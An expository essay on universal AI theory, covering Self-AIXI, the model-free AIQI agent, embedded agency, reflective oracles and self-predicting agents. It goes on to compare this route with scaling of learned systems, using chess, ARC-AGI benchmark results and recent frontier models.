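Planning took most of the computing time in the tiger tasks, and some later universal agents don't use it. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies, and uses the second to predict its own behaviour. To evaluate an action, it simulates what would follow if it then behaved as predicted, whereas AIXI assumes the best possible action at every later step. Self-AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

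An agent can reach the best plan this way without searching for it. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5, and the right button leads to a second choice between rewards of 2 and 0. If the agent expects to choose 2 only one time in ten, the right button's expected reward is 0.2, so the agent presses left. But an occasional random press of the right button brings it to the second choice, where it can see that 2 is better than 0. As it learns to expect that it will choose 2, the right button's expected reward rises towards 2, and the agent starts pressing right.

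Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agree with Cole Wyeth that the original proof of Self-AIXI's asymptotic optimality depends on unjustified assumptions. They make the agent act at random in a small, fixed share of cycles. They prove that its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable if its mixtures include the true environment and its own policy. ε depends on how often the agent acts at random.

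### AIQI: predicting rewards without a model of the world

Self-AIXI still has to learn how its environment works, whereas Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts only how much reward will follow each action. Most practical reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, is also model-free, meaning that it works without a model of the environment. Kim and Lee present AIQI as the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically ε-optimal in general environments.

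For each cycle, AIQI adds up the discounted rewards over the next H cycles and rounds the total down to one of M levels. A Bayesian mixture predicts the rounded total for every available action. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

These totals arrive late. Suppose H is 4 and the agent is about to act in cycle 101. It can calculate the total for cycle 97, which is the sum of the rewards from cycles 97 to 100. But the total for cycle 98 includes the reward from cycle 101, which the agent hasn't received yet. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in turn. The one for cycle 101 learns from the totals for cycles 97, 93, 89 and so on, and three others handle the cycles in between. In general there are N predictors, where N is at least H.

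Kim and Lee prove that for any ε, one can choose these settings so that AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable in every environment of the class. The required settings can be demanding. If values lie between 0 and 1, each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and ε is 0.1, then H = 66, 1,000 levels, 104 predictors and one random action in every thousand cycles meet their conditions. They also extend the result to discounts that fall faster than geometrically.

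The main condition is that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own future totals. This is hard to satisfy because those totals depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. The theorem gives no limit on how long the learning takes. Since AIQI never stops taking some actions at random, it will eventually try any fatal action that it keeps having the chance to take.

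AIQI can also fail to learn from someone else's actions in cases where AIXI would succeed. Kim and Lee prove this with a task that gives a reward only at the end of each round. The reward is 1 for pressing button 1 at every step, 0 for starting with button 1 and then pressing something else, and a small amount, say 0.3, for starting with any other button. The agent watches a player who starts with button 1 but keeps pressing it to the end in only 15 per cent of rounds. AIQI learns that starting with button 1 has earned 0.15 on average, so it starts with another button and gets 0.3. An agent with a model of the environment could work out from the same records that it would earn 1 by pressing button 1 at every step.

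Kim and Lee tested AIQI with context-tree weighting as its predictor. They compared it with the 2010 agent on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each experiment eight times. AIQI chose actions much faster, and it did better on all three tasks when both agents had the same limited computing time.

The comparison favours AIQI, which had 100,000 cycles while the older agent had only 10,000. Veness and colleagues needed five million cycles to reach optimal play in Kuhn poker. Kim and Lee also cut the older agent's simulations in the grid from 500 per action to 40 to save time, and they acknowledge that it can play optimally with far more computation. The experiments therefore show that AIQI uses computing time more efficiently at first, but not that it ends up playing better.

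AIQI's theorem does not cover the version that was tested. That version had only as many predictors as there are cycles in each total, and the proof requires more. In the two card and hand games, it also had only nine levels of reward. If each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, nine levels meet the theorem's conditions only when ε is about 11 or more. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing in these games even with enough predictors. The context trees also restrict AIQI to recent bits, as they did the 2010 agent.

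## What changes when the agent is part of its own world?

Self-AIXI and AIQI learn from their own behaviour, and the proofs about them assume that their hypotheses cover that behaviour. AIXI cannot meet this condition because it considers only computable environments but is not computable itself. None of its hypotheses describes a world containing AIXI or another agent that uses its decision rule.

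*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic. A robot, by contrast, is an embedded agent because it is part of the world it acts on. It has no well-defined boundary where percepts come in and actions go out. It is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts, and it may be able to reason about and improve itself.

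### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI ran on an impossible computer inside the head of a robot it controlled, and pulling a rope would drop an anvil on the robot. Critics doubt that AIXI would understand why it shouldn't pull the rope, an objection they call the anvil problem.

AIXI can represent part of the danger. Some of its environment programs print nothing after the rope moves, and others print a reward of 0 in every later cycle. But none of them represents the anvil hitting the computer that chooses the actions. If the anvil would scramble the computer but leave the camera working, AIXI would still plan as if it would pick the best action in every later cycle. Its closest approximation to the truth is a false hypothesis with similar consequences, such as that the motors respond at random after a blow.

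Experience could lead AIXI to such a hypothesis. If smaller weights have cracked the lens or jammed an arm, a short program about falling weights might predict that an anvil would do more damage. But the agent has never seen its percepts stop, so how far it extrapolates depends on its prior. Watching an anvil crush an identical robot would help only if AIXI's hypotheses linked what happened to that robot to its own future percepts.

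Survival can also mislead the agent. Suppose it thinks a button is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10 per cent chance of destroying it at each press. If it survives 50 presses, it will put the probability that the button is dangerous at about 0.5 per cent. It will reach the same figure if the button is dangerous and it has been lucky, because only a surviving agent can update its estimate. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, along the history it actually lives through, falls to zero whatever the true risk. AIXI may keep a high estimate for actions it has not taken, so it could go on avoiding those while becoming overconfident about a danger it faces every day.

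### Missing probability: death or ignorance?

In Levin's version of the mixture, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Martin and colleagues treat the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose another reading, in which these programs have merely failed to make a prediction and the agent does not know what comes next.

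The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 in every cycle. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. Cycle t counts 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risk is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

and the agent plays safe. Under the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst continuation that is possible. If no reward can be lower than 1, the agent counts on at least 1 per cycle after the predictions run out. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and it becomes the better policy.

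The readings agree if 0 is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, just as death does. They disagree if rewards are negative. Under the death reading, an agent that expects −1 in every cycle of its life would gain from dying, but under the worst-case rule it has no reason to seek an end to its percepts. The worst-case rule also has a technical advantage, because a program can approach its values steadily from below. This is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards are negative.

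Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Their first doubt seems right, because whether a program stops printing depends on the program. A good program for the robot's world might print zeros forever after the anvil falls, leaving no probability missing.

### Two agents that predict each other

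Because AIXI leaves itself out of its hypotheses, it also cannot model agents as powerful as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If the first is going to choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But the first can predict that too, and would choose tails instead. If both make definite choices, at least one must have predicted the other wrongly. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither program ever finishes.

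Players who meet repeatedly might learn to predict each other. A Bayesian player can do this if its prior gives the other player's actual policy a positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players meet this condition and maximise expected reward, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

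It is hard to find a set of policies that satisfies this condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a small set that works. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until its partner defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

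Adding the best reply to the set doesn't solve the problem, because it changes what the other player expects and therefore that player's best reply, which may be missing from the first player's hypotheses. Two AIXIs face the same difficulty with a much larger set. Each considers only computable opponents, but neither is computable, so they aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

### Oracles for machines that use the same oracle

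An ordinary halting oracle doesn't help in matching pennies because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and a player that uses the oracle is not one. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can call the same oracle.

Every question to the oracle has the form "Does machine T print a 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give any answer, including a random one.

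A machine can query an oracle about whether it will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answered yes 70 per cent of the time, the machine would print a 1 only 30 per cent of the time, so the correct answer would always be no. But if the oracle always answered no, the machine would always print a 1, and the correct answer would be yes. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The machine then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random only in that case.

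In matching pennies, each player uses the oracle to find out which choice has the higher expected payoff. If the second player chose heads 60 per cent of the time, the first would always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails. Their choices are consistent only if both choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

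Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose hypotheses cover that set. They also proved that one such oracle is limit computable, because a program can search for consistent answers to the first question, then the first two, and so on, with increasing precision. The oracle cannot determine whether programs halt. If it could, a machine could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, with no randomness left to resolve the contradiction.

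Even with a grain of truth, an agent may play badly when the rules of the game are also unknown, because a bad prior can stop it from exploring. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, and prove that agents using it over this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment they share. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tools to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The original work on Self-AIXI had only assumed that such an agent was possible.

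But all the agents must use the same oracle, which partly explains how they coordinate. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. A shared oracle determines which one both drivers follow. If their oracles differed, the drivers might collide even though each reasoned consistently.

### Treating actions as data

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole record of alternating actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. In their paper on embeddedness failures, they test it on an environment where the reward equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. AIXI's mixture contains a program for this environment, so its total log loss on the rewards stays finite whatever the agent does. But at least one sequence of actions makes joint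 AIXI's total infinite.

Joint prediction allows this failure because a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose one hypothesis gives each action a probability of 0.5 and correctly predicts, with certainty, that the reward will match the action. It gives each cycle a probability of 0.5. A second hypothesis gives the actual action a probability of 0.9 and the actual reward 0.6, so it gives the cycle 0.54. The second gains weight relative to the first, although it is worse at predicting rewards. If some program generates the actions, the mixture also contains a hypothesis that predicts both actions and rewards correctly, and this hypothesis eventually outweighs the others. The failure therefore requires actions that no program can generate.

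Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would choose such a series of actions itself, so they have not shown that it behaves badly in practice. They also show that if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it can learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this works for environments that involve chance, but the question is open. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) applies the warning to models trained on whole transcripts, since learning actions and responses together does not by itself show that a model approximates a mixture of environments.

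### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, keeps joint prediction but enlarges the set of hypotheses to include the agent. Each hypothesis is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent uses a Bayesian mixture of these universes to predict its own next action and the percept that would follow each possible action. Both actions and percepts change the universes' weights in the mixture. In Self-AIXI, by contrast, the agent's actions affect only its beliefs about its own policy.

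Meulemans and colleagues define several agents that use this mixture. One plans its whole future, as AIXI does, and ignores its predictions of its own actions. The others extend Self-AIXI's method by planning one or more steps ahead before relying on their predictions of themselves. Once the mixture has learned to predict choices that already reflect k steps of planning, planning k more steps has the effect of planning 2k, and so on. Under further assumptions, these agents approach unlimited planning. They could also, in principle, handle the scrambled robot better than AIXI, because a universe in which a blow makes the robot act erratically would predict those actions.

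Meulemans and colleagues' central convergence theorem shows that the mixture's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities if the mixture gives the true universe positive weight (a "grain of truth"). This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe may therefore change which universe is true. They find sets of universes that avoid this problem, using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. They prove that such an inductor exists: a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query.

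Self-prediction can make cooperation rational between similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. The agent gives 45 per cent probability to universes where both cooperate, 45 per cent to those where both defect, and 5 per cent to each of the other two outcomes. Cooperating would rule out every universe in which it defects, leaving a 90 per cent chance that the other player cooperates too. The expected rewards are

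cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

so the agent cooperates. An agent that treated the other player's choice as independent of its own would put the chance of cooperation at 50 per cent either way. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and would defect.

The first agent follows evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. The second follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because today's large models also estimate conditional probabilities. Being embedded is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. A causal theorist can accept that the players are similar and still point out that defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. Against an exact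 copy, though, the evidential agent earns 2 and the causal agent earns 1.

The universal prior gives some reason to expect agents to be similar. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe where two agents share it takes roughly 1,000 fewer bits to describe than one where they have unrelated policies of that length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That may not be enough to justify cooperation. With the rewards above, cooperating has the higher expected reward only if the chance that both players make the same choice exceeds 3/4.

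They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about similarity. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices the agent never makes, such as whether its partner would have matched a defection. Reaching an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions. The framework also requires each agent to give every possible history a positive probability, so that it can evaluate actions it did not expect to take.

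### A wrong model or an unfinished one?

The case for abandoning AIXI as a model of real agents is that an agent embedded in its world is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, let alone of every computable alternative. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, build this limit into the definition of an agent. Their agent is a finite machine inside an environment such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can carry out any computation. The environment always has more capacity than the agent. They give the agent the goal of behaving in increasingly complex ways that its past still makes predictable, and show that any agent that stops learning falls short of this goal. The result does not automatically extend to agents that maximise reward, but it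 addresses a limitation that AIXI, by definition, does not have.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer to extend the theory. They consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program with access to random numbers can approximate it ever more closely. They are less convinced by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's more radical proposal, which treats the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. The proposal seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI partly as a foil but also as an inspiration, because they want to understand embedded agents as well as they already understand dualistic ones.

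The extensions have made the most progress on self-reference. In theory, a universal agent can now hold consistent beliefs about itself and its equals, which critics had said was impossible in principle. But the agent still has unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already compute anything it needs has no use for a faster processor. Genewein and colleagues' description of universal AI as "theoretically well understood" fits a lone agent outside its world much better than a robot that could be damaged, copied or upgraded.

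## How does search over large learned systems compare with the universal-agent route?

Most of the engineers who built today's capable AI systems started with a flexible kind of program rather than a definition of an ideal agent. They adjusted the program until it predicted data well, and kept the changes that raised its scores. This is also a search through possible programs. It covers far fewer than AIXI considers, but ordinary computers can carry it out.

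### A search in small steps

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the log loss on some examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with more examples.

A network with a single weight w could predict coin tosses by giving heads the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Suppose w starts at 0, so p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, each head adds 1 − p to w, and each tail subtracts p. After one head, w is 0.5 and p is 0.62. After a second head, p is 0.71. Solomonoff's predictor would reweigh every hypothesis about the coin after each toss, while this network keeps only one value of w and adjusts it. Large language models are trained by the same procedure, with billions of weights.

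People, not gradient descent, choose the network's design and training data, largely by trial and error. Programs now automate part of this work by testing many designs and settings. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. They attribute this more to many small improvements than to rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

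After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use more computation than the original training on text.

The model can also search while in use, by writing out a line of reasoning, checking it and starting again, or by producing many answers and choosing one. The amount of search varies widely. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs contests on Chollet's grid puzzles, describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. The model's more thorough mode used 138,000.

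| | AIXI | Large learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | All computable environments | Whatever a network of the chosen design and size can compute, extended by any tools it can use |
| Prior | Halves with each extra bit of program length | Implicit in the design, the starting weights and the training method |
| Method of search | Weighs all programs at once and drops those that contradict the data | Gradient descent on the weights, trial and error over designs and data |
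| Planning | Evaluates every possible future up to its horizon | Habits learned from reward, plus sampled reasoning at the time of use |
| Data needed | As little as possible, on average under its prior | Up to trillions of tokens of text, then many scored attempts |
| Cost | More than any computer could supply | Finite, though computation for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year |
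| Guarantees | Highest expected reward under its own prior | No comparable theorem for the complete system, so developers rely on tests and measured trends |

AIXI considers every program in its class, so it can't overlook one. But training a network by gradient descent may settle on a worse rule even when the network can represent exactly the right one.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for the empirical route in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argues that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so vastly more of it is available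 within a decade or two, and the hand-built parts tend to make it harder to use.

Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. Many chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, though the Go programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

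Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use more computation without limit. He wants researchers to build into their systems only the means of discovering knowledge, and to leave out their own ideas about space, objects or other minds.

AIXI is an extreme application of this advice, since its formula contains nothing specific to chess, space or objects. But its computable version, AIXItl, gains little from extra computation. Each bit added to the maximum program length doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster would let it consider programs only about ten bits longer.

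Genewein and colleagues use this problem to qualify Sutton's argument. They agree that if intelligence depends on search, more computation should produce more intelligence, but they say that giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one more move by each player multiplies the number of lines of play by about 35 × 35, or 1,225. A program that lists every line would therefore need more than a thousandfold increase in speed to search that much further.

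Chess programs became strong by searching more selectively, skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move and estimating who is winning without playing the game out. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned through self-play to estimate who was winning and to pick out promising moves. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Genewein and colleagues attribute breakthroughs in general to improvements of this kind, including better priors, rules of thumb and simplified models of the problem.

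The two accounts partly agree. Sutton accepts that an agent needs good approximations, but he wants the agent to find them through its own search. AlphaZero fits both accounts, because its more efficient search came from learning. They differ on how much people still have to supply. Sutton notes that modern vision networks retain convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image, so some human knowledge about images has survived. His lesson also comes from fields where search and learning eventually worked best. Their success there is a good reason to try them first in a new field, but it doesn't show how much computation or human design they will need.

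### A bound from above and trends from below

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. The report places artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI on a scale based on Legg and Hutter's measure, with AIXI at the top. AGI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

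They extrapolate from below, estimating that each year the computation available per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

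Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to ASI, which could happen together. Developers could keep scaling up present methods or find new ones. Large numbers of AGI systems could work together as an organisation, or AI could speed up AI research and so improve itself. The case for scaling doesn't require each system to become much cleverer. They think it would be hard not to call millions of human-level systems superintelligent if each ran far faster than a person.

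They also list obstacles. High-quality text may run out later this decade. Self-improvement may stall if systems produce new ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them, and physical experiments take time however fast the researcher thinks. They conclude that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, but allow that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

AIXI sets an upper limit on this development because no agent can score higher on the scale. This limit supports the modest conclusion that nothing in the theory makes human performance a ceiling. It is much less useful for estimating how far a real machine could exceed human performance, because AIXI's definition ignores running time.

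Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone connects the theory to practice. They find some theoretical support for taking current training methods further, but describe the arguments as incomplete and inconclusive. The record of the learned systems does not depend on whether trained networks approximate universal prediction.

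### What learned systems have done

In 2015, five years after the context-tree version of AIXI, a DeepMind team that included Veness and Legg reported that a neural network had learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It learned each game from scratch with the same design and settings, and overall it did about as well as a professional games tester. AlphaZero followed in 2017. These systems were specialists, since a network trained on one Atari game could not play another without retraining.

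Recent systems are much broader. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, with 65. The Hindustan Times's *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 69.9 per cent to 65.5 on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, but trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 51.4 to 53.9 on an office-automation benchmark. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 directed more than a thousand copies of itself for eight days to write an operating system that boots on a laptop.

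The largest jump was in robotics. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which the model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 for its predecessor. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic employee who predicted that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". One simulated benchmark is weak evidence for that prediction, but the result is striking for a general model. Anthropic says the model also improved on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

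Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, gave it a range of harder and less standard jobs. One was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. The model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games on the first try. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he still finds important areas where the model falls well behind people.

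The context-tree approximations of AIXI have too little memory to attempt most of this. But comparing their results directly with Fable's is an unfair test of how well they learn, because they started with no data and Fable had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A fairer comparison needs problems that nobody has seen before.

### Short programs and frontier models on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 edition of Chollet's benchmark, comes closer to this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. Most puzzles combine two or more rules, and the designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

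A universal predictor would look for short programs that output all the grids in an ARC puzzle, then read off the missing one. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, made this practical with CompressARC, which starts a new network with random weights for every puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The network turns random noise into grids. Gradient descent reduces the total number of bits needed to specify the particular noise, measured by a KL divergence, and to correct the network's errors on the known grids, measured by log loss. The network produces the missing grid along with the others, so a short description of the known grids also yields a guess at the answer.

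CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights, solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, spending about 20 minutes on each. Liao and Gu also trained a standard image network on the example grids of each puzzle, and it solved 0.75 per cent. Compression doesn't fully explain the difference, because they designed CompressARC's network to treat rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions of a puzzle alike, and they used the training puzzles to refine that design. A brute-force search over rules, without any neural network, had already solved 40 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 excludes puzzles that brute-force search can solve, and CompressARC solves only about 4 per cent of it.

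*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It evolves short programs, keeping and varying those that compress the puzzle best. Hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. AlexNot produces a set of weighted answers, roughly as in a Bayesian mixture, and a person can read the program behind each one.

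The highest score below comes from combining several different language models, as described in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the benchmark.

| System | Approach | Puzzles used | Score | Cost per puzzle | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Compresses each puzzle separately | Unspecified | About 4% | No price given | ARC Prize |
| AlexNot | Evolves short programs | Public | 13.3% | $0.000035 | Case and Danger |
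| NVARC | Small networks trained on synthetic puzzles | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 | ARC Prize |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Combines both | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.5% | No price given | Case and Danger |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Language model with long reasoning | Verified by ARC Prize | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Repeatedly revises its answers | Verified by ARC Prize | 54% | About $30 | ARC Prize |
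| Several language models | Combines their answers | ARC Prize leaderboard | 72.9% | $38.90 | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |

The language models scored far higher, and their scores date from late 2025 to early 2026, so current models probably do better. AlexNot was about 63,000 times cheaper per puzzle than Opus 4.5. Neither price is the full cost, because AlexNot's leaves out the human work behind its pattern-matchers and the price of using Opus is not the cost of training it.

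The test sets also differ. AlexNot scored 13.3 per cent by solving 16 of the 120 public puzzles, which its designers could study in advance. Case and Danger call this score on par with the top private scores of 2025, but only a private test could confirm that. The combined score is better evidence that AlexNot adds something, because it comes from hidden puzzles. The exact gain over NVARC's 24 per cent is uncertain, because the 2025 contest used different puzzles for its running leaderboard and its final scoring.

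Keeping the test puzzles hidden doesn't completely remove the advantage of prior exposure to similar ones either. Gemini 3's more thorough mode used ARC's colour code correctly even though ARC Prize's prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, which suggests that similar puzzles were common in its training data. NVARC's developers generated 103,000 synthetic puzzles. CompressARC had only the puzzle it was solving to learn from, so its learning may be more impressive than its score of 4 per cent suggests.

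### Letting a language model propose the programs

Explicit program search can also use a language model to decide what to try. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs for a given problem. It prompts a language model with a few good ones to write an improved version. A separate checker runs and scores the new program, and the best programs go into the collection. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, worked similarly.

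One task given to AlphaEvolve was to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. Anyone can verify the method with algebra, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the language model's other proposals were.

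The language model supplies a learned prior. Suppose the right program is 60 bits long. Blind coin flips would produce it about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A language model given the problem might propose it once in a million attempts, which in Solomonoff's theory corresponds to a code in which the program takes only about 20 bits. Learning makes the search practical because plausible programs are tried early, but it can also make an unusual, correct program so unlikely that the search never finds it.

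Jeremy Berman applied the method to ARC by having a language model evolve rules written in plain English. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports that his system scored 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, up from 53.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for an earlier version that evolved Python programs. The language models also improved a lot in the months between the two versions, so the switch to English may explain only part of the gain.

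Search guided by a learned network can still fail. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) describes a system that searches for programs and trains its network on what it finds. The system beat search without learning when both had the same number of attempts, but it solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

All these systems need a checker. ARC Prize argues that current AI can reliably automate a task if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and something can verify the results. Algebra can be verified completely, but the examples in an ARC puzzle verify a rule only partly, because a wrong rule may also fit them all. Many valuable tasks, such as choosing a good research question, have no quick check.

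### What a scaling trend can support

This bears on the first kind of confidence, the belief that a method would produce general intelligence with enough data and computation. People have built and used learned systems with wide-ranging ability, which is strong evidence that training and search can produce it. AIXI's theorems could not establish this, because they apply to a calculation nobody can perform. The belief that more training and search will close the remaining gaps depends on extrapolation.

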